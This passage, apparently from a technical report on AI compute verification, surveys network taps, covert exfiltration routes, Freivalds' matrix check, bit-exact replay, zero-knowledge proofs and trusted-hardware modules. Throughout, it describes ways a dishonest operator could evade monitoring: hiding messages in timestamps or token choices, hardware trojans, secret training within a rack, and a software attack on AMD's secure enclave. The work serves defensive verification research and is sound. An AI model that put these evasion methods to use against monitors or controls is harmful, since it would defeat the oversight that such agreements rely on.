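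### At the edge of the data centre

A tap on the building's outside link can record much more, because users and operators normally have to communicate with the accelerators through it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a process that would handle a user's question to a chatbot as follows:

1. The tap captures the question as it arrives on an optical fibre. A passive tap diverts perhaps 5 or 10% of the light, while an active tap receives the whole message, holds it briefly and sends it on.
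2. A programmable chip separates the question from the routing information around it and calculates a hash of the question. Computers usually discard routing information, so the prover might be unable to reproduce a hash that included it.
3. The tap adds the time, signs the record and sends it to the verifier as a commitment. The prover can watch this link through a splitter of its own.
4. The prover stores the question. When the answer leaves the building, the tap hashes that too, and the prover keeps a copy.
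5. Later, the verifier challenges the record. The prover loads the original question and answer into a secure cluster, which recalculates the hashes and checks that the work complied with the rules.

The prover can't swap in a harmless question at the last step, because its hash would be different. The verifier never receives the text, but it could hash common questions to look for a match. Cankaya therefore recommends dividing the traffic into pieces in a way that makes such guessing impractical.

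The volume of traffic is small. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each token takes about 250 bytes with its packaging, so the total is 0.77 gigabits a second. Even with 100 times that traffic, parts for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the site's price. Germany's stock exchange already uses similar equipment, with dozens of programmable taps recording trading traffic.

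### Encrypted and meaningless traffic

A tap can hash encrypted traffic as easily as plain text, but the hash is useful only if somebody can decrypt the original traffic later. With ordinary encryption, the prover can keep the keys and supply them with the data. Cankaya says this fails when the keys exist only inside a sealed part of the processor that hides them even from the machine's owner. Nvidia is moving towards encrypting the links inside its systems this way, but Google's and Amazon's AI chips don't encrypt them.

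An inspector can read other traffic but cannot interpret it without more information. A block of numbers passing between two accelerators could come from a permitted model or a banned one. The prover would have to label the block with its job, model layer and training step so that someone could rerun that step and compare the numbers.

Some data is unpredictable, such as the last digits of a server's temperature reading or of a time in nanoseconds, and a prover could choose those digits to spell out a message. The hash would still match when the verifier issued a challenge. Operators can reduce the problem by sending fewer diagnostic reports and agreeing on a rigid format for them. Active taps can also delay messages to a fixed schedule and rewrite their headers, as the Secure Gateway Device does in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

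### Why training traffic is harder to capture

During training, groups of accelerators work on different examples and repeatedly combine the resulting corrections to the model. Cankaya calculates that the links for this traffic could carry 204.8 terabits a second from one 256-GPU unit, about 270,000 times the chatbot traffic from a unit of the same size.

Storing all the traffic would be infeasible. If only hashes were stored, the prover could rerun the training to recreate the data, but small rounding differences would change the numbers, and changing even one bit produces a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore proposes putting a splitter on every link and recording one randomly chosen link at a time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would produce a manageable 20 gigabits a second. The tap could store the samples rather than their hashes, so that inspectors could accept a close match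 when they reran the work.

Sampling works only on links that the tap can reach. Splitters work on optical fibre, but accelerators inside a rack often communicate over copper. Tapping copper would need new hardware from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects a lead time of at least a year before manufacturing. The racks are also growing. One current Nvidia design links 72 GPUs by copper, and a planned one links 576. Some groups of Google's chips exceed 9,000, so an entire frontier training run could fit inside one group and send no traffic through a tap between groups.

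It might be easier to show that no large training run is taking place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference workloads naturally have a property called compartmentalisation, which frontier training workloads can't have. The paper proposes protocols to check for this property without revealing confidential information. If they work, the prover could keep serving customers while the verifier ruled out frontier training. Verifying an agreement that allowed some training would still require evidence about those runs.

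### Limiting what the declared work cannot explain

A module doesn't have to observe what happens inside the data centre if the verifier can predict what data should leave it. Hidden work is of little use to the prover unless its results get out. The more accurately the verifier can predict the outgoing data from the declared work, the less room the prover has to hide anything else in it.

Suppose a language model chooses each token from a list of 100,000. If the verifier had no idea what to expect, each token could carry a hidden message of up to log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. Now suppose that rerunning the declared model gives the same token 99% of the time and one particular alternative 1% of the time. A cheater who kept to those frequencies could hide on average only

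−0.99 log₂(0.99) − 0.01 log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

per token, or about 0.5% as much.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a system based on this idea. All traffic passes through a verifier's interlock, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random and asks the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. To protect secrets, the prover could rerun the work inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could rerun it inside an enclosure the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The paper gives only a rough plan for a prototype, but earlier work on a related problem includes some measurements.

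In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls a server and hides a stolen model in its answers to users. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their checks limited the hidden information to below 0.5% of the output, with a false-positive rate below 1%, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. They estimate that inference servers produce around a terabyte of tokens a day, which would still let the attacker hide up to 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a large model at that rate would be slow, but the attacker could send out an enormous amount of text.

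Exact recomputation would leave a trojan less room to act undetected. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that modern inference software can reproduce its output exactly, without slower settings, if whoever reruns it has the right information. Recomputation still could not check the temperature readings or other unpredictable data.

Cankaya estimates the total covert bandwidth of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Smuggling out even 0.01% of the cluster's normal output would take 160 to 320 kilobits a second. With strict controls on outgoing traffic, the covert bandwidth might fall to about 100 bits a second. Cankaya calls these figures informed guesses and had no data on real traffic. At 16 bits per token, 100 bits a second is about 540,000 tokens a day, the length of several books. That is far too slow to move a model but could easily carry the conclusions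 of a secret research project.

### Closing the other routes

The prover could also avoid the tapped link. MIRI surveyed the physical routes out of a server rack and ways to block them.

| Route | Demonstrated or estimated capacity | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 100 kilobits a second through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, jamming, radio sensors |
| Ultrasound in air | 180 kilobits a second at 6 metres | Metal sheets, bends in the air ducts, inspection |
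| Vibration through metal | 17 megabits a second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, vibration isolation |
| Power cables | Several megabits a second | Filters, added electrical noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second | Grounding, a tank where the water falls through air |

The limit on any of these routes is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S* ÷ *N*),

where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the range of frequencies available, and *S* and *N* the strengths of the signal and the noise. Enclosures weaken the signal and jammers add noise. To hold a one-gigahertz channel to a kilobit a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need openings for air, power and coolant, which makes that standard hard to meet.

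MIRI keeps the cost down by tolerating data transfer of a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three years. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' price. This excludes guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

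The tolerance looks less safe for a large site. Eight of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold 576 GPUs, so a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 174 such groups. Unless a second barrier stopped the signals at the outer wall, five kilobits a second from each group would add up to nearly 870 kilobits a second, several times the rate that Cankaya says would carry 0.01% of the site's output.

These estimates are also recent. Cankaya's note, last updated in April 2026, put radio leakage from memory chips among the fastest known routes, at around 1,000 bits a second. MIRI's survey in May listed a demonstration 100 times faster. Further surprises seem likely, because the survey took only three weeks and nobody has built the proposed defences as a complete system.

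### Work that stays inside

A tap can miss undeclared work completely if the results stay inside the monitored area. Cankaya considers secret work within a single copper-linked rack arguably the worst case, and thinks Nvidia's planned 576-GPU rack could by itself train a model comparable to today's frontier models. The prover could start the job with a short hidden command and leave the finished model in the rack.

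The usual reply is that the prover gains little until it gets something out. Sending the model through the tapped link would be conspicuous, and the enclosures would make every other electronic route very slow. Someone could still carry it out on a drive, so the verifier needs guards, cameras and unannounced inspections. Tapping the links to storage would also help, since it could reveal an undeclared model being loaded or saved.

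This reply is reasonable for a prover that wants to stay in the agreement. It is weaker against one that plans to leave, because that prover can wait until it has expelled the inspectors and then use the model on site. Regular memory wipes would limit what the prover could accumulate, but only if inspectors found every hidden drive. The verification module can still be small, but the trusted computing base must also include the enclosures, the filters and the people guarding the building, because the claim that nothing bypassed the module depends on them.

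## Can a small trusted chip check the work of a large untrusted one?

Records of an accelerator's traffic are useful only if somebody can check that the declared work produces the recorded results. Repeating all the work takes hardware as powerful as the accelerator, and the verifier may have no reason to trust that hardware. But some calculations are much easier to check than to perform. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer is quick.

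### Freivalds' test

AI models spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Freivalds published a fast way to check a matrix product in 1977. If an accelerator claims that *AB* = *C*, the checker does the following:

1. Choose a list of random numbers, *r*.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result, to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare the two answers.

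If *C* is correct, the answers agree. The checker only has to multiply matrices by lists. The three multiplications in the test take about 6*n*² operations, while multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the standard method takes about 2*n*³. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the check takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations and the full product takes about 1.1 × 10¹², roughly 2,700 times as many.

For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) and *Cr* is (41, 94), so the checker catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by zero, so the checker misses the error.

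If *r* contains only zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives this by holding every number in *r* fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry. At most one of that number's two possible values can hide the error. Twenty checks with fresh random lists cut the chance of missing a wrong product to less than one in a million and still take about 140 times fewer operations than the full product. Choosing the random numbers from a larger range makes each check more reliable. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, one check misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/*p*, according to *Maverick* (2026). With *p* near 2⁶¹, that is about one in 2 × 10¹⁸.

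These odds hold whatever trojan the accelerator contains, provided it commits to *C* before the checker chooses *r*. The proof in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) depends on that order. If the accelerator had *r* = (1, 1) in advance, it could add 5 to one entry of *C* and subtract 5 from its neighbour, and the errors would cancel.

### What makes the test harder to use

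Accelerators round their results, so even a correct product usually leaves a small mismatch. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) therefore measures the normal mismatch on each device and sets a tolerance. In one trial, a corrupted product gave a mismatch of 0.00201 against a tolerance of 0.000606. A trojan that kept its changes below the tolerance would pass. The exact version of the test needs whole numbers, and converting a model to whole numbers changes its results slightly.

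Every matrix also has to reach the checker. At two bytes per number, the three matrices in the example hold about 400 megabytes, which take 32 milliseconds to cross a 100-gigabit link. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (an illustrative figure) finishes the product in 1.1 milliseconds. A checker on that link could therefore check only about one product in 29.

The matrices include the model's weights, which the prover wants to keep secret. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment to the weights isn't enough for Freivalds' test, because the checker has to multiply the actual numbers. So the checker would have to work inside the prover's building and reveal only whether the product passed.

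How much work the check saves also depends on the shape of the matrices. Generating one token for one user means multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, and checking the result takes as much work as the multiplication. If the accelerator serves 64 users together, the check takes about 63 times fewer operations than the multiplication. On real hardware, the advantage in time is smaller than the operation count suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the test on three kinds of chip and found that its running time relative to the multiplication fell as the matrices grew, but was higher in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Accelerators have special circuits for large BF16 products, and the check's long, thin products use those circuits inefficiently.

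### An old trusted chip and a new untrusted one

Other researchers had already extended efficient checking from single products to longer calculations. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2015) designed ASICs, which are chips built for one job, to carry out one of these methods. Their system, Zebra, pairs a fast chip from an untrusted modern factory with a slow one from a trusted old factory.

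The untrusted chip performs a calculation made of layers of additions and multiplications, and returns the result. The trusted chip then sends it a random query about the last layer. The answer turns the claim about that layer into a claim about the layer before it, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim about the inputs, which the trusted chip can check itself. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, in arithmetic modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, the trusted chip would accept a wrong result with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

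Both chips cost money and energy, so Wahby and colleagues compared the pair with a single trusted chip that does the whole calculation on the old process. The pair wins only if both of these conditions hold:

- The untrusted chip's process is more than a decade newer than the trusted chip's.
- The calculation consists naturally of additions and multiplications modulo a prime, and has tens of thousands of them. It also helps if many can run in parallel.

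With a 350 nm trusted chip and a 7 nm untrusted one, Zebra was about as efficient as running the calculation on the trusted chip alone for a 1,024-point number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and two to three times more efficient for larger ones. These results come from simulations and a cost model. Even where Zebra is more efficient than the trusted chip alone, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the calculation unchecked on the modern chip.

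The trusted chip also needs secret data prepared in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, it could use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in a day. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, Wahby, Ji and colleagues later acknowledged that the original comparison had left out the work of preparing the data, and designed a successor that counts it.

A verification module would easily meet the first condition, since 130 nm chips are about two decades older than current accelerators. The second is harder to meet because AI models round their numbers and make many comparisons, both of which are inefficient to express in the arithmetic Zebra uses.

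### Repeating the work without revealing the answer

Cankaya's working draft takes a less mathematical approach, in which a second accelerator repeats a sample of the work. A small trusted device, the instructor, manages an untrusted accelerator, the executor:

1. The prover gives the instructor the recorded inputs, the claimed output and the details needed to repeat the job.
2. The instructor checks the recorded data against the earlier commitments.
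3. It sends the executor everything except the claimed output.
4. The executor does the work and returns its result.
5. The instructor compares the result with the claim.

The instructor needs only simple logic for hashing, comparing and managing files, although Cankaya thinks it may require custom FPGAs. The nearest precedent in the draft is TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small "sentry" checks a processor's work before any output can leave. Its prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware description code, only slightly more than the code for the smaller of the two processors that Parfait's developers verified.

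Withholding the claimed output stops the executor from copying it. Suppose the prover records a disguised message from a secret project as a chatbot's answer. A sabotaged executor that received this text would return it, and the instructor would find a match. Without the text, the executor would have to guess it. This protection works only if the output is hard to guess. If the output is a single yes or no, a guess is right half the time, so the instructor should compare long outputs or the model's internal numbers.

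The protection fails if the executor can compute the false answer itself. Suppose one manufacturer made both the prover's accelerators and the executor, and put the same trojan in all of them. When a prompt contains a secret pattern, each chip runs a much smaller model instead of the declared one. The outputs match, so the instructor accepts the record, and the prover can use the computing power it saved for hidden work. Only the executor needs the trojan, because the prover can program its own accelerators to run the smaller model.

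This attack is limited because the executor receives only what the instructor sends it, so the false answer has to follow from that material. The prover can use the trojan to skip declared work, but it can't easily pass off the results of hidden work as a chatbot's answer, because the executor doesn't have those results. The prover could try to hide them in something else it supplies for the replay, such as the random seed that decides which token the model picks. The instructor should therefore accept only seeds that the prover could not choose freely.

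The obvious defence is to buy the executor from a different manufacturer. Cankaya wants the replay devices to come from independent suppliers and share as little code as possible. The instructor could also recalculate a few numbers itself. One entry in the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes only about 16,000 operations. If the executor first committed to all its intermediate results, checking 299 random entries of a product would give a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of the entries were wrong. A trojan that altered only one entry would probably escape these spot checks.

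### Making the two results identical

Simply comparing outputs works only if uncompromised machines produce exactly the same output, and AI accelerators often seem not to. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

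*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a 2026 paper by Cankaya, finds that most of this variation is predictable. The order of additions depends on five things, which the prover would have to record:

- the model of accelerator
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the prover divides the work among accelerators
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the accelerator processes together

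Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number. The exception in the tests was some code for models with compressed weights, where Cankaya found that parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia accelerator on an ordinary processor. For one kind of block from a four-billion-parameter model, it matched every number from four types of accelerator: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the more complicated attention block, it reproduced all 71 million numbers in a test with 4,000 tokens. The executor therefore no longer has to be the same kind of chip as the prover's accelerator, so a verifier worried about trojans could use processors from a supplier that the prover doesn't control.

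Emulation is slow, but sampling reduces the total computation. If 0.1% of the prover's records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. For a large model and typical requests, the paper's estimates imply that checking that many in a day would take about 30 high-end server processors, including a tenfold allowance for emulation overhead. Very long requests and ten times as many samples would raise that to nearly 3,000 processors.

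The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Repeated runs of several such models gave identical results, so extending the emulator to them looks feasible. The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia hardware. Training is harder to repeat exactly because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making a small training run repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2%. The effect was much larger for some ways of splitting a model across accelerators, which lost 64 to 89% of their communication speed.

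Developers could avoid rounding differences by doing the calculations in whole numbers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs with this method, but the prover would have to change how it runs its models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a second accelerator

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show, without revealing the weights, that a model produced an output. The verifier could check the proof on its own computers, so it wouldn't need an executor in the prover's building, and a trojan in the prover's hardware couldn't make a false proof pass. Cankaya treats this as a second plan for when the technology matures.

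The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured two existing systems on models with seven billion parameters in November:

| Task | Length of text | Time to produce the proof | Compared with ordinary running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (zkLLM) | 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341 times |
| Inference (zkLLM) | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249 times |
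| One step of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times |
| One step of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM's original figure, partly because it used a better GPU. On hardware like that used for the 341-fold measurement, *Sable*'s overhead would be very roughly 35- to 55-fold. However, *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, hides them at a similar speed, but its published result is for short texts.

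An overhead of a few hundred times is tolerable if the prover has to prove only a small sample of its work. Proving one request in 100,000 at a 341-fold overhead would add about 0.3% to total computing. Proving fine-tuning at the same sampling rate would add as much as 11%.

Lim and Yong reduce the work further by proving only parts of each calculation. They divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 21 minutes. An audit had a 1.9% chance of selecting a single false piece in the middle, so it would take 160 separate audits to have a 95% chance of selecting it at least once. The verifier also has to choose the pieces after the prover has committed to the whole run. In a test on a small model where the commitments determined the choice, a cheating prover could try a new set of commitments every 12.5 milliseconds until the selection missed the false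 piece.

Most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so its output may differ from what the accelerator sent. In Lim and Yong's tests on a smaller model, the two versions chose the same next token about 85% of the time. Proving the accelerator's exact rounding is still an open problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to do it for training, using spot checks on committed results, and think a working prototype would take about three years. They estimate their method would slow training by less than 10%, not counting the work of producing the proofs.

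A valid proof can also be nearly meaningless. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a standard proof shows only that some set of secret weights gives the claimed output. A dishonest prover could choose weights that make the calculation trivial. The prover therefore has to commit to an approved model's weights in advance, and the proof has to refer to that commitment.

### What a correct answer does not show

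All these methods test whether the declared model turns the declared input into the declared output. They don't show which machine did the work, when it did it, or what else it was doing. Lim and Yong say that even a proof of every piece would not establish how much physical computation took place.

Suppose a group of accelerators can produce 385,000 tokens a second, but the prover declares only 300,000. Every answer might pass the check, but 22% of the capacity would still be unexplained. That capacity might have sat idle or been used to run a banned model.

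Exact replay can expose some hidden work. If the prover declares a batch of 64 requests but secretly adds a 65th, the extra request can change the rounding of the other 64 answers, so that the replay doesn't match. This isn't reliable, because some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 models, also makes each answer independent of the batch size, so a hidden request wouldn't change the other answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

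Cankaya proposes accounting for the rest of the capacity by simulating how much memory and processing the declared work should have used, and comparing that with what the hardware can do. But the verifier has to know how fast the hardware can run, because a prover with secretly better software could finish the declared work early, report that it had taken all day, and use the spare hours for something else.

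## Which required functions make the module bigger?

The smallest useful module hashes the traffic on a link and sends out the hashes. It needs no processor, firmware, clock or secret key. Most proposals include more functions, and people have to inspect each one and prove it correct. Silicon area is a poor guide to the added difficulty, because some functions need very few transistors but are still hard to trust.

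### The hashing circuit

SHA3-256, a standard hash function, keeps a running state of 1,600 bits. It takes in a message 1,088 bits at a time and scrambles the state in 24 rounds after each block. A core that does one round per clock cycle at 1 GHz therefore handles

1,088 ÷ 24 × 10⁹ ≈ 45 billion bits a second.

A 400-gigabit link needs nine of these cores, since eight would handle only 363 gigabits a second. The blocks of one message have to pass through the same core in order, so the module splits the traffic into nine streams and hashes each one separately.

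Counting the logical operations in the definition of SHA-3 gives about 9,100 simple gates and 1,600 storage bits per core. Nine cores need roughly 96,000 cells, plus some control logic. That is nearly twice as many cells as in the earlier 50,000-cell example, but they would fill only about 0.06 mm² at the density of the 28 nm chip in the four-chip test. A chip made on an older process would have a slower clock, so it would need more cores. At an illustrative 200 MHz, the link would need 45 cores. These would fill about 2.2 mm² at the density of the 90 nm chip, and inspectors could still photograph the whole area.

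The repetition also makes the design easier to verify. Engineers have to prove the correctness of only one core and the circuit that distributes traffic among the cores, and inspectors can compare the finished cores with one another. However, about two-thirds of the gates are XORs, so the designers should choose a cell library in which XOR and XNOR look different.

Nine cores are enough only if the messages are long. A 64-byte packet hashed on its own would occupy a core for as long as a full block, and a link carrying only such packets would need 19 cores. Cankaya's tap hashes groups of packets together, which avoids most of this waste.

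### The part that turns light into bits

Before the cores can hash data, a transceiver has to turn pulses of light into bits. On the fastest links, the pulses have several levels of brightness and blur into one another, so the transceiver contains a signal processor that works out the most likely bits and corrects errors. Equipment makers buy this processor ready-made from suppliers that keep its design secret. Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one country's security agencies have to trust the result.

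A trojan in the signal processor could make a correct hashing circuit useless. Suppose it drops every packet that carries a hidden marker. The cores would correctly hash everything else, and the prover would leave the missing packets out of its own records, so every hash would match.

Slower links might reduce the problem. Cankaya estimated chatbot traffic for a unit of 256 GPUs at only 0.77 gigabits a second, which one core could hash at 17 MHz. Older transceivers that distinguish only light from dark can handle that speed with much less signal processing, so an agreement could require them at the monitored boundary. They would be far too slow for training traffic. The verifier could also put transceivers from two suppliers behind an optical splitter and compare the hashes.

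### Adding duties one at a time

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives sizes for the circuits that handle signatures and random numbers. The best published figure for a complete security chip comes from *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a version of OpenTitan fitted into a larger 22 nm design. The table combines these figures with results from earlier sections and rough estimates explained below.

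| Duty | Size | Can inspectors check the hardware? | Can engineers prove it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing at 400 gigabits a second | About 96,000 cells | Yes | Yes |
| Fast optical link | A bought-in signal processor | Only with the supplier's secret layout | No, because it is partly analogue |
| Reading packet addresses | Small if the formats are fixed | Yes | Yes, if the formats are fixed |
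| Signatures | Under 9,000 gates | Yes | Yes, with much more computing |
| Random numbers | Under 100 gates | Mostly | Only the digital part |
| Secure start-up | 1.7 mm² at 22 nm for the whole security block | Yes, slowly | So far only in parts |
| Updates | About 20 lines of code to count approvals, plus rewritable memory | Not the firmware that arrives later | Each version needs a new proof |
| Storage | About 78 gigabytes for three months of one accelerator's log | Difficult for bought-in memory | The module can keep a hash instead |
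| Tamper detection | A mesh, sensors and perhaps a battery | Yes, by hand and with tests | No |
| Programmable rules | Perhaps a billion transistors | Very difficult | Not for every future program |
| Halting the accelerator | Under 40,000 transistors per licensing block | The block, but not easily the accelerator around it | Not without the accelerator's design |

**Packet reading** stays simple if the tap interprets only the addressing information around each packet. One hash may then cover the end of one answer and the start of the next, so the verifier can challenge only a stretch of traffic rather than a single answer. In Cankaya's draft, the prover supplies a list of what each stretch contains, which the later analysis checks. Rewriting packets to remove hidden messages takes more logic. The most advanced device Cankaya found for this job was a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody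 had yet built one as fixed logic in an FPGA.

Gate counts can understate how much work **signatures** add to checking a module. Petrie's signature circuit is about as big as one hashing core, but Parfait's certificate signer took hundreds of times longer to check than its password hasher. A module that signs also has to protect a private key in the prover's building. It wouldn't need the key if its cable led straight to a guarded machine belonging to the verifier, since nobody could then alter the hashes on the way.

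Generating **random numbers** takes even less space. Petrie cites a random-number source with 70 transistors, but its unpredictability depends on tiny physical fluctuations that no one can confirm from a photograph. Where each message only has to be different from the last, a counter in one-time memory can replace this source. Petrie estimates that the counter would need about 2,000 bits of memory for daily licences over five years.

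**Timekeeping** can also happen outside the module. Cankaya has the prover and the verifier record when each hash arrives, so that the module can't hide messages in its timestamps.

**Secure start-up** becomes necessary once the module runs firmware, because the module has to check the firmware before using it. Ciani and colleagues' security block is small enough to photograph, but it contains a processor, memory, and circuits for hashing and public-key arithmetic. The interactions between these parts make the whole block much harder to prove correct than a hashing core. *TitanCFI* (2024) describes an OpenTitan design with 128 kilobytes of working memory. At six transistors per bit, that memory needs about six million transistors, roughly as many as 160 of Petrie's licensing blocks, but its repetitive structure makes it easier to check than the count suggests.

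**Updates** raise the question of who may change the firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. If both states have to sign, neither can change the firmware alone, but a state exploiting a flaw could refuse to sign the fix.

**Storage** doesn't have to make the trusted chip much bigger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of an accelerator's operations would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second, or 78 gigabytes in three months. The module can keep the log in ordinary memory and only a hash of it in protected storage. The hash would reveal any change to the log but would not stop somebody from destroying it.

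**Tamper detection** relies on parts that don't appear in the RTL, such as a conductive mesh around the device and sensors for voltage, radiation and temperature. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers revealed little about their defences, so a rival state would find it hard to rely on these products. A box that only shows evidence of tampering is simpler, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

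### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

Programmable rules add the most hardware. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules and sign a certificate recording whether the work complied, so developers would not have to reveal their models to an outside auditor.

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have as much computing power as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell accelerator, so that it could recalculate samples of the accelerator's work. If the number of transistors rose in proportion to computing power, the processor would need about 1.1 billion, or 27,000 times as many as a licensing block. This estimate is crude, and Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power could be workable. A processor that recalculated a hundredth as much might need about 11 million transistors.

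The module would also need secure start-up, a clock, random numbers, public-key cryptography and storage for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links to other accelerators would alone take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's. They expect designing the processor block to take 10 to 40 person-years, and hope to reduce the work by starting from an open project such as OpenTitan.

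The guarantee processor is still far smaller than the accelerator, and its designers could publish everything about it. But inspectors would have to check a general-purpose computer, its firmware and the rules for changing that firmware.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment needs no new hardware because it uses security features already in commercial processors. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory so that the machine's owner can't easily read it. It also signs a hash of the software at start-up, which is a form of remote attestation. AMD and Intel sell processors that protect whole virtual machines this way, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode is similar.

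The technology's main advantage is that companies already use it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) cites private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and Google, and argues that commercial demand could pay for much of what an inspector would need. Petrie and Aarne also see a use for the technology in domestic regulation and in testing automated checks before dedicated hardware is ready.

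Past attacks are discouraging for a treaty. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites four attacks presented at leading security conferences between 2024 and 2026. WeSee used malicious interrupts, which are signals that pause a running program. BadRAM and Battering RAM made different memory addresses point to the same location. TEE.fail used a device placed between the processor and its memory.

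*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on the part of AMD's first-generation system that is meant to make updates safe. Each firmware version gets its own key. The processor repeatedly hashes a root secret, with more hashes for older versions. Version 5, for example, gets the result after 250 hashes, and version 4 after 251. Someone who breaks version 4 can't undo a hash to obtain version 5's key.

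The attack went around this protection:

1. Shen and Qin exploited a flaw in how the chip's permanent start-up code decrypts firmware, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021.
2. They used the flaw to run their own code on the processor's security core.
3. They exploited the fuses that hold permanent settings and secrets, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing.
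4. They recovered the root secret, from which an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

The attack used only software. A user who insisted on the latest firmware would have received a valid signature from a machine running something else.

A treaty would also expose these systems to attacks that their makers usually leave out of scope. Shen and Qin note that commercial designs generally don't aim to stop people with physical access, which the prover has because it owns the building. The vendor's keys are another weakness, because Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a hardware key could produce convincing reports without having the chip.

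Even if the environment hasn't been compromised, part of the machine is unmonitored, because the operator could start a second virtual machine that the report doesn't cover. Gloria Z calculates that hidden work on 1% of the GPUs at a 10,000-GPU site would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

| | Fixed-function tap | Guarantee processor | Trusted execution environment |
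|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties must trust | The hashing circuit, transceiver and cabling, and later the equipment that analyses the records | The processor, its firmware, its enclosure and the keys that approve updates | The commercial processor and accelerator, their firmware and the makers' keys |
| How the rules change | New analysis software elsewhere | An approved firmware update | New software and a new expected hash |
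| What inspectors can check | Everything except the transceiver fairly easily | Possibly everything, with much more work | Very little of the silicon |
| Readiness | Similar commercial taps exist | Needs a new design | On sale |

The tap has the smallest trusted base at the point of capture. The other two designs do more of the verifier's work there.

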